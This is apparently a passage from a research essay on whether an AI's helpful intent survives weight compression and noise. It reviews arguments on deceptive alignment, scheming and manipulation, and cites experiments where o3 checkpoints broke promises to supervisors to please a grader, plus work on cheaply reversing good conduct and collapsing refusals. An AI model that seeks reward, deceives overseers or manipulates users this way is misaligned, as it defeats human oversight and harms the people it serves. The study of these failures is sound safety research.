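To get these bounds, they wrote Python programs that adapt a language model to a task, and counted the programs' bits. Some contain compressed training examples and train the model on them when run. Others contain a small set of extra weights or a compressed prompt. The count excludes standard code libraries, which are treated as part of the language, and the work of finding the program. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were school arithmetic, translation from English to French, and following instructions.

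Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph of English, raised the largest model to 72.2%. Most of those bits probably had nothing to do with arithmetic, because the prompting methods did best at the shortest lengths and their Python script alone takes up about 3,700 bits, which would leave some 650 for the prompt. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the same model to 78.4%, and far longer programs hardly improved on that. Translation took similarly few bits. Instruction following took more, and the models did their best on it only with programs of slightly more than a megabyte.

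All these figures are for models that had been through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, but not post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the two smaller models before and after post-training. Before it, SmolLM3 kept improving at arithmetic until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. Olmo3 with 7 billion weights needed about 0.6 megabytes for its best arithmetic and 3 megabytes for its best instruction following. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, though the paper's conclusion gives a figure of less than one kilobyte. Post-training had included training data for both tasks, which could explain part of the drop in program length.

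The experiment measured instruction following, which is different from helpful intent. The test contains requests that a computer can check, such as a minimum number of words. It gives full marks to a model that writes a fraudulent letter of the requested length and none to a model that asks what the letter is for, even though the second model may be the one trying to help.

Post-training moves information about a task from the program into the weights, which the conditional measure counts as free. The description gets shorter, but the task does not become intrinsically simple. Compression changes those weights, so it can also change the length of the description. "Try to do what the people in charge want" could be a very short description given a large model that has a good grasp of people, and a much longer one given the pruned version. A short conditional description therefore supports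 the compression claim only if whatever it refers to in the weights also survives compression.

### The dispute over whether "try to help" is short

Christiano's *Corrigibility* describes one kind of agent that represents human preferences as people's answers to the question of how happy they would be if it took a given action. Given a way to predict those answers, the rest of the agent needs little description. It considers some actions, predicts the answer for each, and takes the action with the best predicted answer. Christiano thinks the important predictions, such as whether the overseer would object to being misled, are easy. He makes this claim mostly about situations like those in training, and leaves the predictor's reliability elsewhere as a separate problem.

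Harms thinks corrigibility is simple in a stronger sense. *0. CAST* describes it as "the simple, underlying generator" of several kinds of good conduct, including obedience, transparency and willingness to be shut down. If so, a single principle would replace a list of rules. A reader objected that if corrigibility includes obedience, it must include all the complexity of the orders people might give. Harms replied that obedience follows from the principle and isn't part of its definition. This is a fair reply, since the rules of chess stay short even though they allow many possible games. But Harms also compared his one-sentence definition to a checksum, a short number that people can use to verify a file they already have but not to rebuild it. He grants that readers who don't already understand corrigibility may not get a clear idea of it from his sentence.

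In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong argues that helpful intent takes a long description. He imagines a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through the family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. A loyal valet would pick a representative selection. But the old man might say he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows he also likes flattery. Or he might be going senile, want to decide as he would have in his prime, and misremember what he was like then. In these cases, it is unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control.

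Armstrong thinks an AI could learn a list of forbidden methods, such as threats, lies and emotional abuse. But the list would not solve this problem if the AI could persuade anybody of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. He concludes that strong corrigibility can be defined only by comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ought to have ended up believing and valuing. That comparison requires a nearly full account of human values, and an AI that had one could simply act on it.

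Christiano replied that the pleasantness of the conversation doesn't matter. If he asked the AI what it was trying to achieve and it answered that it wanted him to adopt some value, he would tell it to stop, and it would. To continue, it would have to lie, and keep lying to protect the first lie. He thinks that failure is conspicuous enough to make a clean dividing line. Another commenter made a similar point about motives, saying that a valet who talks about administrative costs is being helpful if he does it because his employer is frugal, but not if he does it to make his own research easier.

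Wei Dai answered Christiano with a case in which an honest AI has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to go through the arguments on some question and presents them as clearly as it can. The user asks whatever he likes, gets truthful answers, and still ends up convinced of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen, but said he was hoping for an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, not one that removes the possibility of moral error.

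Much of this disagreement is about what the description may take for granted. Suppose a pre-trained model has a million concepts that a program can single out. Naming one of them takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is just over a million. If "do what the people in charge want" combines five of these concepts, about 100 bits are enough. Christiano and Harms make roughly this calculation. Armstrong asks what the concept of what people want contains, and whether any model has a version of it that would still give the right answer for the senile employer. If the model's version is crude, the same 100 bits specify a crude sort of help.

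They also have different standards in mind. A crude concept may be good enough for 95% of an assistant's work and useless for the rest, so the description could be short at a moderate δ and very long at a high one. Armstrong himself thinks moderate corrigibility would be useful on the way to something better. The compression claim, as people usually state it, requires a short description only at a moderate δ. It would be reasonable to grant that helpful intent has one given a good language model, provided one grants the same to its competitors.

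### Rivals that are just as short

"Do what the people in charge want" and "do what the people in charge will reward" have nearly the same length. Training text about people also covers reward, so a model doesn't have to build either concept from scratch. Under a strict simplicity rule, which real training only loosely resembles, each additional bit halves a disposition's prior probability. A rival disposition ten bits shorter would start with an advantage of about a thousand to one.

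Harms points to competing goals that more closely resemble helpful intent. An AI whose goal was to help a person get what they want could achieve it by changing the person so that they wanted something easy. The obvious fix is to add that the AI must not manipulate people, then that it must be cautious in case the training went slightly wrong. Leaving out either addition gives a goal that is simpler than the intended one but worse. Harms expects these additions to lead either to corrigibility or to something considerably more complicated.

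Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that simplicity favours a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own long-term goal later. A helpful model has to contain a pointer to what people want. Almost any long-term goal would give a deceptive model a reason to behave well, so its goal can be whichever is shortest to specify, and it can work out the good behaviour by reasoning. Hubinger noted that this reasoning takes time, so a preference for fast computation favours the helpful model.

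Carlsmith examined this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and gave it limited weight. A capable model has to represent what people want anyway, if only to predict them, so a helpful model needs extra bits only to point to that representation as its goal. The bits a deceptive model saves by having a simpler goal are then probably few compared with the capacity of a large network. Carlsmith also distinguished a goal that is short to describe in some language from a goal that takes few weights to store, since a goal can be one without being the other. The second kind of simplicity could affect training directly, because it would free weights for other uses.

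In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the assumption behind Hubinger's comparison that a network has something like a separate slot for its goal, so that a shorter goal makes a simpler network. They think that describing a network's goals is mostly a way of summarising its behaviour, and they see no good reason why training would produce such a slot. They also rejected a related argument, which holds that deception is likely because many more goals lead to it than to honest good behaviour. They argue that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, since far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit both, yet networks do generalise.

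I think this is a good objection to confident predictions of deception, but it is equally a problem for the compression claim. If networks have no slot for a goal, there is no short pointer to helpfulness for compression to preserve, and describing helpful intent takes as many bits as describing the habits that make it up.

 

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several simple motivations that would lead a model to score as well as possible in training. Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can adjust training so that a well-meaning model scores nearly as well. But if several of these motivations have short descriptions, helpful intent has to outcompete all of them combined.

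### Evidence that models learn to seek reward

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a model tries out answers, an automated grader scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. A model that seeks reward may behave impeccably throughout this stage. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a model sees that it could cheat on a programming test, reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating, and does the job properly.

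Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish such a model from one that means well. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, each on a different set. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who value honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A model that cares only about what the leaders want should make the same choice regardless of what the grader rewards.

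The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The models also sided with the grader more often as the run progressed across 14 programming evaluations, where the grader's supposed preferences were about trivial points of style.

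This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the rival disposition, at least in a model without safety training. It doesn't always do so. In a course project on Olmo 3, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect and did not find it. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.)

Description length alone doesn't decide which disposition spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative success. In a toy model where reward depended only on an action's quality, a trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait, training could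 not change it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, and tests it on several training set-ups.

A genuine wish to help can spread in this way, because helpful answers usually score well. A wish to score well can also spread, and it has an advantage whenever the grader makes a mistake. This may happen even if reward-seeking takes many bits to describe. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking starts out improbable, but sufficiently varied training makes it dominant. On logarithmic scales, the variety needed rises in a roughly straight line as the starting probability falls, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. If ten extra bits make a disposition a thousand times less likely at the start, a developer who varies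 the training enough will unintentionally cancel that disadvantage.

### How cheap a switch could be

If helpfulness and its rivals all have short descriptions given the same model, they are also close to one another. In the description made of five concepts out of a million, there are about five million ways to replace one concept, so specifying one replacement takes about 22 bits. One such edit might turn "what the people in charge want" into "what the people in charge will reward".

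Christiano argues that a model that reliably predicts when its overseer would object to being misled must have a good idea of what misleads people. A helpful agent uses this prediction to avoid misleading actions, but an agent that sought them out would need the same machinery with one instruction reversed. Whatever shortens the description of the helpful disposition therefore also shortens the description of its opposite.

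A more general version of this applies to anyone who has the original pre-trained model. Whatever disposition a developer has added, switching to another takes at most the number of bits needed to describe the other one from the start, plus a constant, because one can discard the added disposition and begin again. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how much easier releasing a model's weights makes some unsafe task. One could also apply it to a helpful model by looking for the shortest program that makes the model reliably harmful. If that program were very short, it would show that the good conduct could be reversed with few bits, however simple the intention behind it.

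In an experiment on the late version of o3, two sets of training documents differed mainly in which authority wanted what, about one bit of content, and the rate of broken promises went from 9% to 87%. The experiment changed a belief but left the disposition to please the grader in place. Delivering that bit also took further training on a whole collection of documents, so the example shows that conduct can depend on very little information, but not that a small accident would have reversed it.

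If a switch requires one particular edit out of five million, random damage will rarely make that edit, but someone deliberately searching for it can find it. Fine-tuning is this kind of search, since every example gives some information about which direction to go.

In real weights, fewer bits may be enough, because many different changes could have the same effect. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that models expert at particular tasks are so common near pre-trained weights that random guessing and checking can serve as a training method. If one random change in a thousand produced such an expert, about ten bits would be enough to pick one from an agreed list of changes. This finding concerns skill at tasks, not intent, so it doesn't establish whether helpful and unhelpful dispositions lie equally close together.

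The odds also depend on whether the network stores the disposition in a few weights or in thousands of places, which takes more room.

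## Compressibility: how few bits the trained network needs

A rule that takes a hundred bits to describe can still occupy millions of weights, because training doesn't minimise the space a rule takes up. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* shows this in very small networks, trained to decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. The task needs only one hidden unit, a simple calculator between the network's input and output. Some of the 200 training examples had the wrong label, and ordinary training kept adjusting the weights to fit them. The paper's own method, which penalised weights that had to be precise, effectively switched off every hidden unit but one. Its networks came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate on new examples, while the ordinary networks were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above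 it.

Both kinds of network had learned roughly the same rule, but one kind stored it wastefully.

### Measuring bits by volume

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp) describes a sender who has a set of questions with their correct answers and a receiver who has only the questions. The sender transmits a trained network and then a list of corrections to its mistakes. A more precise network takes more bits to send but needs fewer corrections, and the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

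Many weights can vary a good deal without changing the predictions much, so specifying them precisely often wastes bits. Hinton and van Camp found a way to avoid this waste. The sender picks each weight's exact value at random from the range that the weight tolerates. The receiver can later repeat the training and work out which random choices the sender made, so those choices can carry an additional message, and their bits don't count towards the network's description length. In the simplest case, a weight that tolerates noise half as wide as the spread of values the receiver expects takes about 0.46 bits to describe. A weight that tolerates noise only a sixteenth as wide as that spread takes about 3.3 bits.

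Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a similar message, called a two-part code, and measure the cost of its first part by volume. The sender and receiver agree on a network architecture, and therefore on the space of all its possible weight settings. They also agree on a list of hypotheses, each of which is one way of predicting the data. Many weight settings give nearly the same predictions as any one hypothesis, and together they fill some share of the space. The cost of sending the hypothesis is

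bits = log₂(volume of all weight settings / volume of settings that behave almost the same).

If the settings that behave almost the same fill 1/1,024 of the space, the hypothesis takes 10 bits to describe. If they fill about a millionth, it takes 20. The second part of the message encodes the data, and it is shorter when the hypothesis predicts the data well. By this measure, a behaviour is simple if the architecture can produce it in a great many ways, however long its description in English or Python.

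### The local learning coefficient

The volume depends on how much worse the network may get. Write ε for the permitted rise in loss. As ε shrinks, the volume around a trained network shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ,

where λ is called the local learning coefficient. (The exact law has another factor that changes much more slowly.) When λ is large, the volume falls off quickly and the weights have little room for error.

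If the loss rises with the square of a single weight's distance from its best value, the rise stays below ε as long as the weight is within about √ε of that value. The width of this safe range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With *d* such weights, the widths multiply to give a volume proportional to ε^(*d*/2), so λ is *d*/2. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, its safe range doesn't shrink as ε does, and λ falls by 1/2. Large networks have many combinations of weights that can change together with little effect on the loss, so their λ can be far below *d*/2.

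Now suppose an engineer rounds every weight to a grid with spacing *h*. All the settings that round to the same grid point fill a small cube with volume *h*^*d*. If the cube may be about as large as the safe region, then *h*^*d* ≈ ε^λ. Each weight has about 1/*h* possible values and needs log₂(1/*h*) bits. Taking logarithms and dividing by *d* gives the number of bits per weight:

*b*\* ≈ (λ/*d*) · log₂(1/ε).

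For ε = 1/256, the logarithm is 8. A network with λ = *d*/2 then needs 4 bits per weight, and one with λ = *d*/10 needs 0.8. For a billion weights, that is 500 megabytes or 100. (An average below one bit is possible if the engineer encodes many weights together.)

This derivation drops constants, including *c* and the range of the weights, so the figures show how storage grows with λ, not how large a real file would be. It also compares only volumes, and a cube with less volume than a long, narrow valley can still stick out through the valley's sides. Rounding then does more damage than the formula suggests.

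The same theory gives a rough rule for when adding a behaviour shortens the whole message. With *n* independent samples of data and an average loss of *L* bits per sample, the message takes about *nL* + λ log₂ *n* bits. Suppose a disposition adds 1,000 to λ and lowers the loss by a millionth of a bit per sample. The network with the disposition then gives a shorter message than the network without it only after about 35 billion samples. Urdshals and colleagues note that theory explains such switches from one network to the other well for an ideal statistical learner, but that for ordinary training the evidence is only experimental.

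### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compressibility on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at many points in training. For each copy, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since in the usual units a rise of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the correct next word about 40% less probability. They estimated λ separately, by randomly varying the weights near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

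Over a wide range of training steps, the number of levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Copies from later in training had a higher λ and tolerated less rounding. This is reasonable evidence that the two measures are related, but it doesn't confirm the formula, in which λ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of levels, not to the number itself. Both quantities also rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

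The estimates of λ are also implausibly small, in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so under the formula the largest model would fit in a few hundred bits, about the size of a short sentence. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are probably far from the true values and mainly use them to compare the same model at different stages of training.

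Other kinds of damage gave less clear results. When the researchers replaced some of the weight matrices with simpler approximations, models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less approximation, though the trend levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Models with a higher λ also tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. Noise of the same size for every weight showed no clear pattern, probably because the weights change size during training. To test pruning, the researchers deleted random attention heads (the parts of a language model that draw on earlier words) and retrained the remaining network for 1,000 steps. The loss curves were so irregular that the researchers didn't compare them with λ.

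### Stability allows a short code

A behaviour that withstands noise in the network's weights can be stored in fewer bits, because each weight needs to be stored only as precisely as the behaviour requires. If a weight can lie anywhere within a sixteenth of its range, 4 bits are enough to specify it, and if it must lie within a thousandth, it takes about 10. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber developed this argument in *Flat Minima* (1997), whose title refers to large regions of weight space where the error stays low.

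*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for networks with many layers. Its simplest example is a classifier that multiplies each feature of its input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. The weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and so are the features. If every total is at least γ away from zero, noise in the weights can change an answer only by shifting the total by more than γ.

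This tolerance lets an engineer discard most of the weights. For each weight *c*, the engineer tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 8*c*²/γ². If it lands tails, the engineer sets the weight to zero, and if it lands heads, the engineer changes the weight to γ²/(8*c*), so that its average over many tosses is still *c*. About 8/γ² weights survive. When γ is 0.1, about 800 remain, whether the classifier began with ten thousand weights or ten million. For any one input, the chance that the total shifts by more than γ is at most one in eight. Arora and colleagues add a further random step that makes such errors much rarer.

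Arora and colleagues injected noise into a 19-layer image classifier. The noise was a tenth as large as a layer's normal input, and it faded rapidly as it passed through the layers above. Compressing a layer causes errors that resemble this noise, so the layers above dampen those too, and the stronger the damping, the fewer parameters the network needs. By their calculation, which leaves out constants, the later layers need 1% to 3% of their original weights. For some early layers, the calculation gave more parameters than the layer already had, so it showed no saving. Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why networks do well on new examples, but their guarantee covered only the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) extended it to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

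### A short code does not guarantee stability

The length of the code depends on the volume of the region in which a behaviour survives, while stability depends on the region's width in its narrowest direction. Suppose a behaviour relies on two weights, each between 0 and 1. If one weight can take any value and the other must stay within a band 1/1,024 wide, the behaviour takes 10 bits to specify. It also takes 10 bits if each weight must stay within a band 1/32 wide. But if both weights start in the middle of their bands, shifting each by 0.01 destroys the behaviour in the first case and not in the second.

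Compression also removes spare copies of a rule. Suppose damage ruins each copy 10% of the time, independently of the others. A network that keeps three copies and follows the majority loses the rule 2.8% of the time. Deleting two of the copies saves two-thirds of the space they take up but raises the chance of losing the rule to 10%.

Engineers who study memory faults have seen a similar effect in pruned networks. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) reports that flipped bits caused more errors after pruning, and that the two most heavily pruned networks deteriorated most. In a network with many surplus weights, a random fault will probably hit one that hardly matters. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) adds that a pruned network occupies less memory, so fewer faults hit it.

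The evidence is mixed. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), pruning a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits did not significantly increase its sensitivity to weights stuck at zero, though the results varied a lot between runs. *LEAN* (2026) shows that a developer can train for compactness and stability together. In a normally trained image classifier, corrupting the most sensitive weight did at least 10,000 times as much damage as corrupting the median one, and the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for about a fifth of the total damage. Changing the training reduced this imbalance. The resulting network needed 3.3 bits per weight and, with a small error-correcting code, withstood hundreds of bit flips chosen to do harm.

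Without such training, compressibility can make a network easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that are easy to compress because a few units or a few directions account for most of their computation. A tiny change to the input along one of those directions grows as it passes through the network and can flip the answer. The networks had this weakness regardless of how they had become compressible. An attacker chooses these changes and makes them to the input, not the weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about how rounding the weights affects a disposition encoded in them.

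### The same behaviour with different stability

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that flatness depends partly on which weights are used to represent a function. Many networks use units that pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by 100 and dividing all the weights leading out by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged.

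Suppose the weight leading in is 2 and the weight leading out is 3, so the unit multiplies a positive input by 6. Rescaling by a factor of 100 changes the weights to 200 and 0.03, and the unit still multiplies by 6. Now add 0.03 to the outgoing weight. The output rises by 1% in the original network, where the weight goes from 3 to 3.03, but doubles in the rescaled network, where it goes from 0.03 to 0.06. A large enough factor can make the loss rise as steeply as we like around weights that compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues also proved that in a simple network of this type, if the weights can grow without limit, the region of nearly constant loss around every useful solution has infinite volume, so volume cannot rank one solution above another.

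Urdshals and colleagues avoid the infinite volumes by bounding the space of weights. Rescaling a network multiplies the volume near its weights by a fixed number, which changes *c* but not λ. The objection therefore affects the constants that the formula for bits per weight drops. An engineer who rounds weights to a grid cannot ignore those constants, although adjusting the grid to the size of each layer's weights helps. Noise proportional to each weight does equal harm before and after rescaling, which is consistent with the clearer pattern this kind of noise showed in the Pythia experiments.

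Later researchers looked for measures of flatness that rescaling cannot alter, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The debate was mostly about whether flat solutions do better on new examples, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that in artificial tasks both sharp and flat solutions could handle new examples perfectly. Dinh's example matters for compression because two networks could give the same helpful answer to every question, yet rounding could ruin only one of them. However thoroughly Ana tested an assistant's intent, she still wouldn't know how much rounding it would survive.

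### What the average loss leaves out

The Pythia experiments measured loss averaged over all tokens (words or parts of words). If the intention to help affected one token in 10,000, and losing it raised the loss on those tokens by 10, making the right token about 22,000 times less likely, the average loss would rise by 0.001. The experiments allowed a rise of 0.5, 500 times as much, so compression could remove the intention entirely and stay well within that limit.

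Average loss can also make a behaviour look harder to compress than it is. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a language model uses much of its capacity to memorise text, much of which a particular capability may not need. That capability could remain after far more compression than the model's loss suggests. They leave limits for specific capabilities to future work, and their theory doesn't yet explain what models gain from post-training.

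One remedy is to measure the loss only where the disposition matters. Ana could collect questions on which a helpful answer differs from one that merely pleases the grader, then compress the model until its loss on those questions rises by a set amount. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes what can happen without such a check in systems that compress the prompt rather than the model's weights. The compressor learns to preserve the prompt's meaning, but its training doesn't penalise it for losing whatever triggers a refusal. According to the paper, the model can then understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it.

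### Compressing only what post-training added

Researchers have come closer to measuring a single disposition by subtracting a model's pre-trained weights from its finished ones and compressing the difference. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reduced this difference to one bit per weight, which records whether the weight went up or down, plus one number per weight matrix for the typical size of the change. It then tuned those numbers until the compressed model's outputs resembled the finished model's on 800 short samples of ordinary web text. The scores below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

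| Version of the model | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 38.96 | 13.57 | not reported |
| After post-training | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| One-bit change, before tuning | 41.10 | 18.27 | 6.31 |
| One-bit change, after tuning | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |

Before tuning, the compressed model kept 34% of post-training's gain in truthfulness and 51% of its gain in arithmetic. After tuning, it kept 94% of the truthfulness gain and 73% of the arithmetic gain. Only the tuned result seems to support the idea that good intent outlasts competence. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the untuned compressed model was less truthful than the pre-trained one. The truthfulness test also depends partly on knowing which popular beliefs are false, so it doesn't measure intent alone.

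One bit per weight still comes to nearly a gigabyte for this model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, working with other models, got the best instruction following with a program of slightly more than a megabyte. Urdshals and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 335 million weights by adjusting only 200 numbers and reached 90% of the full model's performance. Ordinary post-training stores its changes much less compactly. When Liu and colleagues approximated each matrix of changes as a combination of 128 simple patterns, the arithmetic score fell to 11.83, below that of the pre-trained model, because the changes were spread over far more than 128 patterns. The changes are still easier to compress than the finished weights, as *DeltaDQ* (2024) also found.

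*Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest to compressing a single disposition, in this case a harmful one. In a Llama 2 model, one-bit compression of the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning reduced the harm by up to 66% and usefulness by less than 10%. So compression can weaken a disposition added by fine-tuning while preserving most of the model's skill. A helpful disposition added in the same way might also weaken, but in this test the original safety training was in the uncompressed original weights.

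Isolating one disposition is difficult because post-training changes many things at once. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models before and after alignment training, using safety-relevant inputs, and estimated how many independent directions the change involved. The finished models received their inputs in a chat format that was new to the pre-trained ones. Without a correction for the format, the estimates were 2.0 to 3.9 times too high. The gigabyte for Llama 2 also covers the chat format and everything else the model learned in post-training, so helpful intent alone could take much less.

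## Random noise: how far the weights can be shaken

Suppose Ana's assistant tries to help the town council only as long as one particular weight is positive, and that weight is 0.1. If we add random noise to it, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight turns negative whenever the noise is below −0.1, which happens about 16% of the time.

If the network has eleven copies of the weight, each with its own noise, and follows the majority, the assistant stops helping only when at least six copies flip, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Adding "follow the majority of these eleven" makes the rule hardly longer, but it makes noise over forty times less likely to destroy the disposition.

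Someone who chooses the change can flip the single weight by lowering it by just over 0.1, and can flip six copies by lowering each of them by that much. The length of a change is the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new ones, so the change that flips six copies has a length of √6 × 0.1, or about 0.24. That is only 2.4 times as long as the change that flips the single weight. With 101 copies, noise would flip the majority less than once in a hundred trillion tries, but a deliberate change would need to be only about seven times as long as the one for the single weight. Copies therefore protect a disposition against random noise far better than against someone who knows where the copies are.

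### Why random changes mostly miss

A network with *d* weights is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Somewhere near that point is a boundary beyond which the assistant no longer gives the helpful answer to some question. Only about 1/√*d* of a random change's length lies along any one direction, including that of the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a random change must therefore be about √*d* times as long as that shortest path to reach it. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is roughly 84,000 times.

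Random noise reaches the boundary roughly when its standard deviation on each weight equals *r*, the total length of the directed change that reaches it. Noise of that size has a total length of about *r*√*d*, where *d* is the number of weights.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for changes to a classifier's input, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. The same geometry applies to weights. They also showed that the factor falls from √*d* to √(*d*/*m*) for an attacker who can search only among combinations of *m* random directions. An attacker who can use 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one that works. Noise that is mostly random but slightly directed can therefore do much more damage than purely random noise.

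The proof requires the boundary to be almost flat. A random change moves the weights about √*d* · *r* sideways, and over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature *R* bends by about *dr*²/2*R*. For the bend to be smaller than *r*, *R* must be more than *dr*/2, which for 7 billion weights is 3.5 billion times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary bends towards the trained weights more sharply than this, random noise reaches it sooner. Fawzi and colleagues found their formula accurate for several image classifiers, but those classifiers have far fewer input dimensions than a language model has weights, so 84,000 is a rough guide to the size of the gap.

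### Refusals hold, then collapse

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four open chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the model along it in steps, up to half the size of the weights either way. This scaling addresses part of the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised. At each step, they gave the model 80 plainly harmful requests and searched its answers for stock refusal phrases.

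The refusal rate hardly changed near the trained weights, but collapsed abruptly further out. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a "safety basin", which in this report's terms is a weight-space basin for refusals. They found a similar shape with another set of harmful requests, and when a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

In their examples from Llama 2, one prompt asked how much a company had invested over two years if it spent $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. Another asked for a tutorial on making and spreading computer viruses. After a random change a quarter of the size of the weights, the model gave the correct total of $12,000 but also began the tutorial. After an equal change in the opposite direction, it refused to write the tutorial but responded that the question about the company was unclear. Changes twice as large produced nonsense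 in both directions. In these examples, whether the refusal or the arithmetic failed first depended on the direction of the change, though one pair of prompts is weak evidence.

The search for refusal phrases counts nonsense as a failure to refuse, so at the far end of the curve the model is broken rather than malicious. Nonsense doesn't explain why refusals collapsed, because Llama 2 stayed fluent until the change reached about 0.4 of the size of its weights, well after refusals had begun to fail. The search also counted some false refusals, because the pre-trained Llama 2 sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

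Peng and colleagues score each basin by averaging the refusal rate over the whole range of changes, so a model that refused every request across that range would score 100. Before any noise was added, each of the four models failed to refuse at most 2.5% of 520 harmful requests. Their basin scores differed more, with Vicuna in the seventies and Llama 3 at 90. Ana could have learned almost nothing from an ordinary refusal test about which of these models would withstand more damage.

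The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an earlier version of Mistral, its score fell from 74 to 21 with the same weights. A developer measuring how well a compressed model's good conduct withstands noise would need to test it with the system prompt it will have in use, and preferably without one too.

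Some bad behaviour is fragile as well. Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak prompts that other researchers had written to make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. Four worked on the trained weights, but fewer worked after a little random noise was added to the weights. An optimizer had fitted some of these prompts to one exact set of weights, which probably explains why they stopped working when the weights changed.

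In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of basin score as Peng and colleagues, but from 100 random directions instead of three. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 3,000 harmless examples, selected to limit the damage to its safety training. The model's failures to refuse rose only from 3.2% to 4.9%, but its basin score fell from 67.7 to 59.3, which means random changes to its weights could more easily weaken its refusals.

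### Whether competence fades first

Peng and colleagues contrast the flat basin for refusals with the models' capability, which they say is highest at the trained weights and falls gradually as the noise grows. If that were right, it would be good evidence for the compression claim, at least under mild damage, because the disposition would hold steady while skill declined.

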